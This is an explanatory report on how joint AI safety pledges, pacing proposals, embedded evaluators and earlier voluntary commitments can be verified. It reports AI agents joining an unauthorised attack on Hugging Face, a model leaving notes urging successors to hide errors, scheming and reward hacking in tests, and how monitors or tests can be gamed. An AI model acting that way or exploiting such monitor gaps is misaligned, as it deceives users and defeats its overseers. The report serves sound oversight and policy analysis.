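# Verifying joint AI safety commitments that depend on third parties

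## What is a safety commitment that depends on third parties?

A safety commitment depends on third parties when someone other than the party making it has to do part of the work. Such commitments are common in artificial intelligence because several companies and at least two states are advancing the technology, and none of them sets the speed alone. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on frontier developers to adopt "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). These developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would limit how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Training would continue, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

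He gave two reasons for writing in September 2026. The first was that AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that July at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, during a test of how well AI agents (programs that take actions on computers independently) could break into software. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) retells the findings of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous behaviour: about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated from one another found an unauthorised message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

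Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, continuing access to its systems and staff. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help judge how it trains its models. Anthropic promised this immediately, regardless of what others did. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that some of this would need government support. Third, the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China.

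### Goals, promises and work left to others

Most of the plan consists of a goal and delegated mechanisms, which are parts that someone other than the promiser must carry out. The goal is for safety work to keep up with capabilities. Amodei wants this outcome, but no one can be said to have kept or broken it on a given day. The delegated mechanisms are the agreement among rivals and the agreement with China. The plan also includes a promise, which is Anthropic's undertaking to let evaluators in. A promise names somebody who will do something, so that other people can later say whether they did it.

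Il Foglio makes nearly the same distinction. Its analysis treats the first step as a commitment, and a believable one because Anthropic gives up money, confidentiality and some freedom of management. It treats the other two as demands that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal risks, also notes that the first step requires no coordination between competitors. Both readings are fair, but they make the first step look less dependent on third parties than it is. Anthropic can give evaluators access without anyone's permission, but it still needs them to carry out the evaluations.

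A joint commitment is a promise that several parties make together, or one that a single party can keep only if others act. Many of the promises about slowing down are also conditional commitments, which bind only while others meet a stated condition. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes one market-leading developer as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and even a sincere developer has no obligation to slow down under this condition until somebody can show that its rivals have done so.

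The same goal can also depend on quite different parties. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for halting work when a model shows dangerous capabilities, describes four versions. The first relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty. Knowing only that "developers will pause" is therefore not enough to determine whom to watch.

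### The employees' letter

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, people inside the companies published a plan that delegates even more. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

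*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the employees' letter. The signatories write that society may need the option to buy time, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, not that anyone slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they do not want a pause but want to be able to have one later, with a third party's support.

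So the letter has a goal (having the option) and a delegated mechanism (the tools), with almost no promise in between. The signatories could not break it if they tried. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI added that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government, which is again short of an undertaking to do anything in particular. Support was uneven too. By a count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first evening, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI arm DeepMind, and Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. (The headcounts came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.)

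Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objected that the wording was too soft. He doubted that better "oversight" would solve anything once self-improvement was under way. His objection also applies to delegation, because signatories can each interpret an unspecified mechanism differently. Fist, Khan and colleagues tried to be more specific in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Their recommendations include technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement, and more government insight into automated AI research. Under their proposal, any necessary pacing would start from stated danger thresholds, past which companies would get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

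### Four kinds of dependence

**Rivals.** Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it may lose its place to a rival that does not. The rival wants the lead that the company would give up. Even rivals that respond favorably may not want the same thing. After Amodei's essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would also admit embedded evaluators, and Musk said that Amodei was right. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This differs from Amodei's commitment because companies could still use their models in private to build the next ones, which is what worries him.

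**Suppliers and contractors.** Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore backs limits on exports of advanced chips, along with action against smuggling and against remote use of data centres abroad. For this to work, chipmakers, resellers and firms that rent out computing power would have to turn customers away, even though they depend on customers for revenue. Contractors pose the same difficulty. For example, a developer might promise to run dangerous tests only on sealed-off computers and hire another firm to build the enclosure. The contractor wants to finish on time and within its fee, and if it leaves one connection open, the developer has broken its promise without knowing.

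**Evaluators.** Evaluators want broad access and the freedom to publish what they find, while developers want to protect their trade secrets and reputations. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies stopped short of full employee-like access partly because of these concerns. Evaluators may also want to be invited back, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that those supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. His point seems right, and if it is, a commitment that depends on evaluators also comes to depend on a government.

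**Governments.** Frontier developers cannot settle the second step among themselves without legal risk. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as such a restriction. If the court found that the agreement had no purpose other than restricting output, a safety motive would probably not save it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver.

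The officials who could grant it have their own aims. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's answer to the essay, "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei and Washington differ partly in degree, since he also wants the American lead to last. Their differences narrowed somewhat during the autumn. By November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

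### What checking a promise involves

Suppose a developer promises not to use a new model inside the company until the model has passed an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its makers intend. Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether the developer is keeping that specific promise. The evidence can come from several activities whose names people often use interchangeably.

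- **Monitoring** is continuous or repeated observation. Here it might be a log that records every time an employee starts the model.
- An **audit** is an examination of past records or practices against a stated standard, by someone who was not responsible for them. The auditor compares the dates in the log with the date of the test.
- An **evaluation** is an assessment of the AI system, of what it can do or tends to do. The alignment test is one.
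- An **attestation** is a formal statement, by a person or a device, that something is true, for which others can hold its maker to account. The head of safety might sign a declaration that nobody used the model early, or a chip might issue a signed record of the program it ran.

Confusing an evaluation with verification does the most harm. A developer may promise to test a model before employees use it, and the model may pass its test on Friday, but the developer has still broken its promise if employees have been using the model since Monday. This is why Amodei wants evaluators to examine the company's conduct as well as its finished models. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express) whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow.

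If the evaluators report no violation, how much an outsider should conclude depends on coverage and detection probability. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that the evaluators could have seen, and detection probability is the chance that they find a violation if one exists. Coverage limits detection probability because evaluators cannot find violations in activity they had no chance of seeing, but they can also miss violations in activity they could see.

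Some invented numbers make the point. A developer carries out 1,000 training runs in a year, and the evaluators can open the records of 200, so coverage is 20%. When a violation is in a record they open, they recognise it nine times in ten. If there is one violation and it is equally likely to be in any of the runs, the detection probability is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Now imagine an outsider who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of such a violation, and assume that the evaluators never raise a false alarm. After a report of "no violation found", the outsider should still put the chance at about 26%:

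(0.30 × 0.82) / (0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26

The clean report has hardly changed the estimate. If coverage had been 95%, with the same skill, an identical report would have lowered the estimate to about 6%.

The real probability of detection is often lower than this estimate, because a violation need not fall at random. A developer that wants to cheat and knows which 200 records the evaluators can open will commit the violation in one of the other 800 runs, where the probability of detection is close to zero. The evaluators can also calculate their coverage only if they know the total number of runs, here 1,000, and usually the developer keeps that count.

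A violation can also go undetected without anyone hiding it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, OpenAI could have truthfully said that its checks had found no problem.

Long reports do not solve this problem either. Anthropic's published documents on the risks of its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

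One remedy is to limit commitments to actions that others can observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, where other states could not detect them from a distance. The pace of AI development is harder to divide this way, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Verifying the "speed limit" on self-improvement that Amodei hopes to agree with China one day would require distinguishing between the two.

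## How can a stated goal be turned into claims that someone can check?

Most public promises about AI safety are too vague to check as they stand. "We will test our models for dangerous behaviour before we rely on them" sounds firm, but a developer and its critics could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the developer had kept it. Anyone who wants to check such a promise can start by asking for seven details:

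1. Who must act (the party)?
2. What must they do (the act)?
3. Which models, systems or records must they do it to (the object)?
4. By when, or from when (the date)?
5. What record will exist if they have done it (the evidence)?
6. Who gets to see that record (the audience)?
7. What happens if the record never appears (the consequence)?

In the example, the party is the developer and the act is testing, but the other terms are vague. "Our models" may leave out unfinished versions that employees already use, and "rely on" could mean many things. A checkable version might read: from 1 January, no employee will run a new model on the company's code until the safety team has finished a named alignment test on that exact version. The company's computers will log every launch, and an outside evaluator will receive the log and the test results each week. If a week's log fails to arrive, the company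 will suspend internal use of the model until it does.

People tend to forget the consequence. Without one, a developer with an embarrassing log does better by sending nothing than by sending the log.

### Splitting a claim into parts

These details work for promises about conduct, but they do not help much with a claim such as "this model is safe to use inside the company", because no single record could settle it. Engineers in other dangerous industries deal with claims like this by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They split the top claim into sub-claims, and split those again, until each is narrow enough that a particular piece of evidence could prove it wrong.

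Suppose the top claim is that a model will not sabotage the company's code. The developer might argue both that the model does not attempt sabotage and that monitoring software would stop an attempt. Either claim would be enough if it were certain. If each has a 10% chance of being false and the two are independent, the chance that both are false is 1%. But a model that hides its intentions well enough to pass the tests may also hide them from the monitor, and the chance that both claims are false could then be close to 10%.

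Other sub-claims support the goal only if all of them are true. The argument about monitoring requires that the monitor was switched on, that it covered every copy of the model, that it recognised sabotage and that somebody read its alerts. An assessor who is 90% sure of each of these can be anywhere from 60% to 90% sure of all four, depending on how likely the four are to fail together.

The most common weakness is a gap between the evidence and the claim it is meant to support. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the company's own practice. When its staff call a model "safer than its predecessor", they mean that it scored better on a set of tests. The scores prove the sub-claim that the model scored better, but whether they prove anything about safety depends on the tests, and researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

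### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, though they called it "morally binding". Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. Sorted into the seven fields, that wording gives this:

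| | Internal controls | Internal team | Outside auditor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Each company | Each company | Each company and an auditor | Each company's board |
| Act | Monitor models | Ensure that controls work | Assess whether controls work | Oversee the other layers |
| Object | Capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats | All controls, monitoring and detection | Controls, monitoring and detection | Reports from teams and auditors |
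| Date | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Evidence | Reports, contents unstated | Reports, contents unstated | Reports, contents unstated | Blank |
| Audience | Board committee | Board committee | Board committee | Blank |
| Consequence | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The companies promised to fix any problems these checks reveal, but the bottom row is blank because they specified no consequence for a check that never takes place.

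The accord's internal controls layer requires controls to be "robust" but gives no test for this, so a company that reads a tenth of its logs could call its controls robust. The same layer also contains the accord's most checkable promise, to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". One unintended break-in would violate that promise, but an outsider would have to learn of the break-in and show that the company had not intended it.

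The internal team must ensure that the controls operate "as intended", which makes the company's own intention the standard. A monitor designed to catch only crude attacks operates as intended even when it misses subtle ones. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) identifies four choices a company must make about such a team: what it audits, whether its members are employees or contractors, how often it works and how much sensitive information it sees. The signatories settled the first two, at least in outline, and left frequency and access open. The paper also finds that audits of the models give the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities, whereas the accord's team checks controls.

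The outside auditor applies the same standard and must be "independent", a term the signatories did not define. Eleven days earlier, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had suggested a definition in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under their conditions, frontier developers would not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment would depend on what it found. The evaluator would also have full editorial control and could publish its findings after a time-limited redaction process.

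The quoted wording includes none of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also lacks a common auditor and a single method of testing. One company could therefore hire an evaluator that meets every condition in the letter, another could hire a consultancy that gets half its income from that company, and both could say they had kept their word.

The board committee is the only named recipient of the reports. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence but did not promise to show the public anything. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually supply some of the missing details, and accepted that it may "make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

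OpenAI's conduct since then shows what the blanks in the accord allow. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said that their work supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-like access that Altman pledged on 12 September. Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree about the shortfall, and OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Mowshowitz is probably right on both counts. Critics can check the pledge of "employee-like" access by comparing the programme with what employees can see, but the accord gives them almost nothing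 to compare it with.

A fuller version of the promise about auditors would not be much longer. For example, the company could promise that by 31 March it will hire an evaluator that meets the Forum's conditions, and that by 30 June the evaluator will publish a report on whether the company's monitors catch a listed set of attacks. It could also promise that if the report is late, it will not begin another large training run until the report is published.

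### Apollo's four claims

Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, thinks much of this talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

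Five days later, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The paper proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This supplies the claims that Cotra found missing, but not the settled methods.

Apollo's concern is scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to subversion: does a model ever try to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors? In November the organisation announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI investigating this. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz takes from OpenAI's announcement:

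1. Nothing in training gave the model a reason to subvert its developers.
2. Rigorous tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) fail to bring subversion out.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using the model.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, that reasoning "would be detectable".

Apollo's wording in October was slightly stronger. Apollo wanted developers to be able to say that tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion, and that subversive reasoning "would be detected". OpenAI's claim about tests is easier to settle because it concerns only what happened in them, but it takes more inference to conclude from those results that the model is safe. The change from "detected" to "detectable" also matters, because reasoning can be detectable while nobody is looking for it.

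**Training.** This claim would be false if a training task gave the model more reward for evading a monitor. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, as well as rewards and available written reasoning from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its staff can also query checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

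They can start with a real case. OpenAI found that, during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users. If leaving such notes earned the model more reward, that would be strong evidence against the claim. This claim is probably the easiest of the four to test because the records already exist, but training involves so many tasks that a bad incentive could go unnoticed.

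**Tests.** One repeatable test in which a model sabotages its overseers would refute the claim about evaluations. Such behaviour is plausible, since OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of a range of frontier models. A pass is harder to interpret. Models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and Cotra warns that training may just have taught them to game the tests. Evaluators can check for this by making it more obvious in some cases that the model is being tested. If the model behaves better in those cases, its good results in other tests deserve less trust.

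Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

A single recorded attempt would refute the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To support the claim, the evaluators would have to search the records of all internal use, but UA.News reports that OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to agreed models and periods. Even within those limits, the evaluators could mistake sabotage for an ordinary bug.

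**Detectability** is the hardest claim to test because it concerns reasoning that nobody has seen. Evaluators can plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors miss. If they plant 300 examples and the monitors catch them all, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, since monitors with that miss rate would get the same result about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This figure applies only to reasoning that resembles the planted examples. A model might also plan something without writing its reasoning down.

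The other results depend on this one because it largely determines the detection probability of any search through the tests and internal records. Apollo adds the practical worry that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. This again raises the question of what OpenAI will do if one of the claims turns out to be false.

### Five principles for a law

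Amodei's November essay would move some of these promises into legislation. Amodei lists five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must carry out testing and auditing.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. They must obey speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. They must pace the frontier.

He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from liability for harm it causes. He also writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. One part is already in place, since evaluators have started work at the company. A law would bind developers that do not volunteer, and it could impose consequences for failing to produce a report.

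Mowshowitz supports the call for independently audited risk reports but doubts that anyone can write the requirement tightly enough to make it hard for xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to game. As an example, he cites Anthropic, which wrote a framework for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He reads the first as written for the law and the second as "for real". He is also unconvinced by testing requirements, because the major developers already test their models before release, and neither the tests nor an audit of them would necessarily constrain what the developers do.

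Mowshowitz's example shows that the document a regulator reads may not be the one that guides the company's decisions. It does not show that Anthropic deceived anyone, because a company may reasonably have a legal minimum and a stricter policy of its own. Splitting claims helps somewhat, because a developer can write a reassuring paragraph about its monitoring more easily than it can produce reassuring raw logs for an evaluator who chooses which days to look at. But if the developer also picks the claims, it can leave out the one that would fail. He therefore asks who decides what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough, and sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer.

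### What would make "pacing" measurable?

The last two principles also need a number. "Slow down" can be checked only if the parties agree on what to measure, how fast it may rise, when measurement starts and which models it covers. Leaving out unreleased models would defeat the purpose, because they help to build their successors. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. That is a specific action, but an outsider would still want to know what the companies did with the spare computing power.

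The parties could cap the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, used in each training run. Compute is attractive because it leaves physical traces, such as chips and electricity use, that others might count. A developer could get around the cap by splitting one large run into two that it describes as separate, or by using more computing power to give finished models longer to work on each problem. A fixed cap also limits only the progress that comes from more training compute, not the progress that comes from better methods. If better methods make training three times as efficient within a year, a run at the same cap achieves what would previously have taken three times the compute.

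**Capability scores.** A limit on test scores comes closer to what people worry about. For example, a developer might agree that no model, released or not, will gain more than ten points on a set of tests in a quarter. It could appear to comply by testing a weaker version, making little effort to draw out the model's best performance, or training it to do badly on those tests. Scores also stop rising once models approach full marks, even if the models keep improving. And one model's score might stay the same while a thousand copies working together got much more done. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents.

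**The share of research done by AI** is the measure most directly related to recursive self-improvement, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. Suppose AI systems complete 900 of a company's 1,000 research tasks (90%). If the company assigns its staff another 800 trivial tasks, the share falls to 50% (900 of 1,800), even though the AI systems do as much as before. The company could also have an employee approve each result and count the work as human. A limit on the amount of work that AI systems do without human direction would be better than a limit on their share, provided someone other than the company defines "direction".

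**Perplexity.** In November OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so outsiders can use its fall over successive models as a rough measure of how quickly the underlying technology is improving. Perplexity also depends on which text the developer chooses and how the model divides it into tokens, and it is misleadingly low if the text was in the training data. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software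 or breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a developer could publish a nearly flat perplexity curve while its agents became far more capable.

Compute limits and capability tests fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. If a developer uses better methods to improve its models without exceeding a compute cap, its capability scores should still rise. A developer that hides its strongest model from the tests must still have used compute to train it. The most credible pacing promise would therefore limit both compute and capability scores, using tests that the developer has not seen. Evaluators would also need to count unreleased models independently, because a developer could appear to meet both limits by not reporting its fastest-improving model.

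## Have AI companies kept their earlier joint promises, and what followed when they did not?

AI companies made three large joint pledges in 2023 and 2024, and outside researchers have examined their record on each. The companies mostly kept promises to publish or join something. They broke some promises that had a deadline or required them to report back. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they kept several of the promises that matter most for safety, such as guarding models against theft.

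In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first pledge, agreeing to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could use them to run the model.

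In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) quotes their promise to take "reasonable precautions". The number of signatories later grew to 27.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and managing severe risks, by the next summit in February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

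Most of the evidence comes from four scorecards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the White House signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) covers the Munich accord. The newest, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies' safety practices in general and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks.

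| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Brennan Center | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Munich, 2024 | No single pledge |
| Sample | 16 companies | 12 companies | 27 companies | 9 companies |
| Rubric | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 8 commitments, each met, partly met or not met | 37 indicators, graded by 7 experts |
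| Evidence | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Published frameworks | Companies' own progress reports | Public information and a company survey, to June 2026 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | No overall score | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Mean 53% | Median 18% | No overall score | Median D- |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | No overall score | Mistral, F |

### Promises the companies kept

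Wang and colleagues cut the White House text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company lets outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, giving a point only where the company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised. They initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

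All 16 companies had reported what their models can do, and all 16 had joined a forum for developing shared safety standards. Both promises were easy to keep. Companies advertise their models' capabilities anyway, and membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, counted as joining a forum.

The promise to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2%. Half of the companies do not make models that produce either, so most of them earned these points without doing anything. The eight that do still averaged 83.9%, which is a better sign that companies kept the promise.

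These scores do not show that the pledge changed how companies behaved. A company that would have published the same reports without signing gets the same score as one that started reporting because it signed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that signatories report what they did for each commitment, partly so that others can see whether signing changed their behavior.

The Seoul signatories also kept part of their pledge. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen, although xAI's was still a draft.

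### Promises they broke

The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of them had a framework on METR's list a month after the deadline, so they appear to have missed it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both are on METR's list. The two accounts are compatible because METR recorded whether a company had published a framework, while the Midas Project checked the framework against everything the company had promised.

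Few companies that missed the deadline published a framework afterward. By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues counted twelve frameworks across all companies, only one more than METR had listed in March.

The Munich signatories promised to be transparent with the public and had three opportunities to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited updates that September, and the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, asked them again in December. Although 85% gave Warner some information, fewer than half used either of the later opportunities. Only six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times.

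Companies that reported nothing probably broke the accord's promise of transparency, though some may have published relevant policies elsewhere. Nobody was responsible for checking, and the signatories had made no provision for independent audits. The Munich Security Conference, which convened the accord, describes the follow-up in *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, mentioning a discussion in Rio de Janeiro and a roundtable in Munich.

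Companies have also weakened promises before they came due. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger limit. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy now recommends that the whole industry consider pausing, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone.

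Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some earlier commitments without clear justification. A company that changes its policy has not necessarily broken it, and may have learned something that warrants the change, but outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when the reasons were unclear.

All four companies also signed the Seoul pledge, in which they promised not to develop or deploy unsafe systems, with no exception for competition. If a developer responded to a rival's release by releasing a similar model that it could not make safe, it could be following its revised policy and still be breaking the Seoul pledge. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

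### Promises outsiders cannot judge

Model-weight security had the lowest average score of the eight White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues report that eleven companies scored zero. (They give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because they count the data company Palantir as 0% in the first and 100% in the second.)

For this commitment, the score mostly measures disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company protected its models, though it may have done so. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it would score zero, and one with poor security could get full marks if its web page was persuasive.

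The Munich ratings have the same problem, because they depend on what companies reported about themselves. In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted the report in question. Google received different ratings for public education in two reports because it gave more detail in one than in the other. It received "partly met" for the report that mentioned only general support for media literacy, and "met" for the one that described specific actions, including a €25 million investment. The Brennan Center accepted every company's claims as true without checking them.

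The wording of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy unsafe systems makes it hard to check, because an outsider needs to know how much risk each company considers too much. Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and a company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

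Inexperience may explain some of these low scores, because AI risk management is new. But a company that adopted its peers' best existing practices would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore make their promises much easier to check by copying one another.

The Future of Life Institute draws on a wider range of evidence, including news reports and safety tests, but it has a similar limitation because its staff cannot verify what individual companies say and have to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The seven expert graders also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so two of them could reasonably give different grades based on the same evidence.

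The grades also do not measure whether companies kept their promises. One indicator used in the grading is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can decline to sign that statement without breaking any earlier commitment.

Testing the models avoids relying on what companies choose to publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, that runs 17 sets of tests. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. But a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the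 material it processed. A single grade for the company's documents would not show this difference between its models.

Such tests cannot replace the scorecards, because they do not reveal whether a developer protected its model weights or shared warnings with rivals.

### Did promises that needed partners fare worse?

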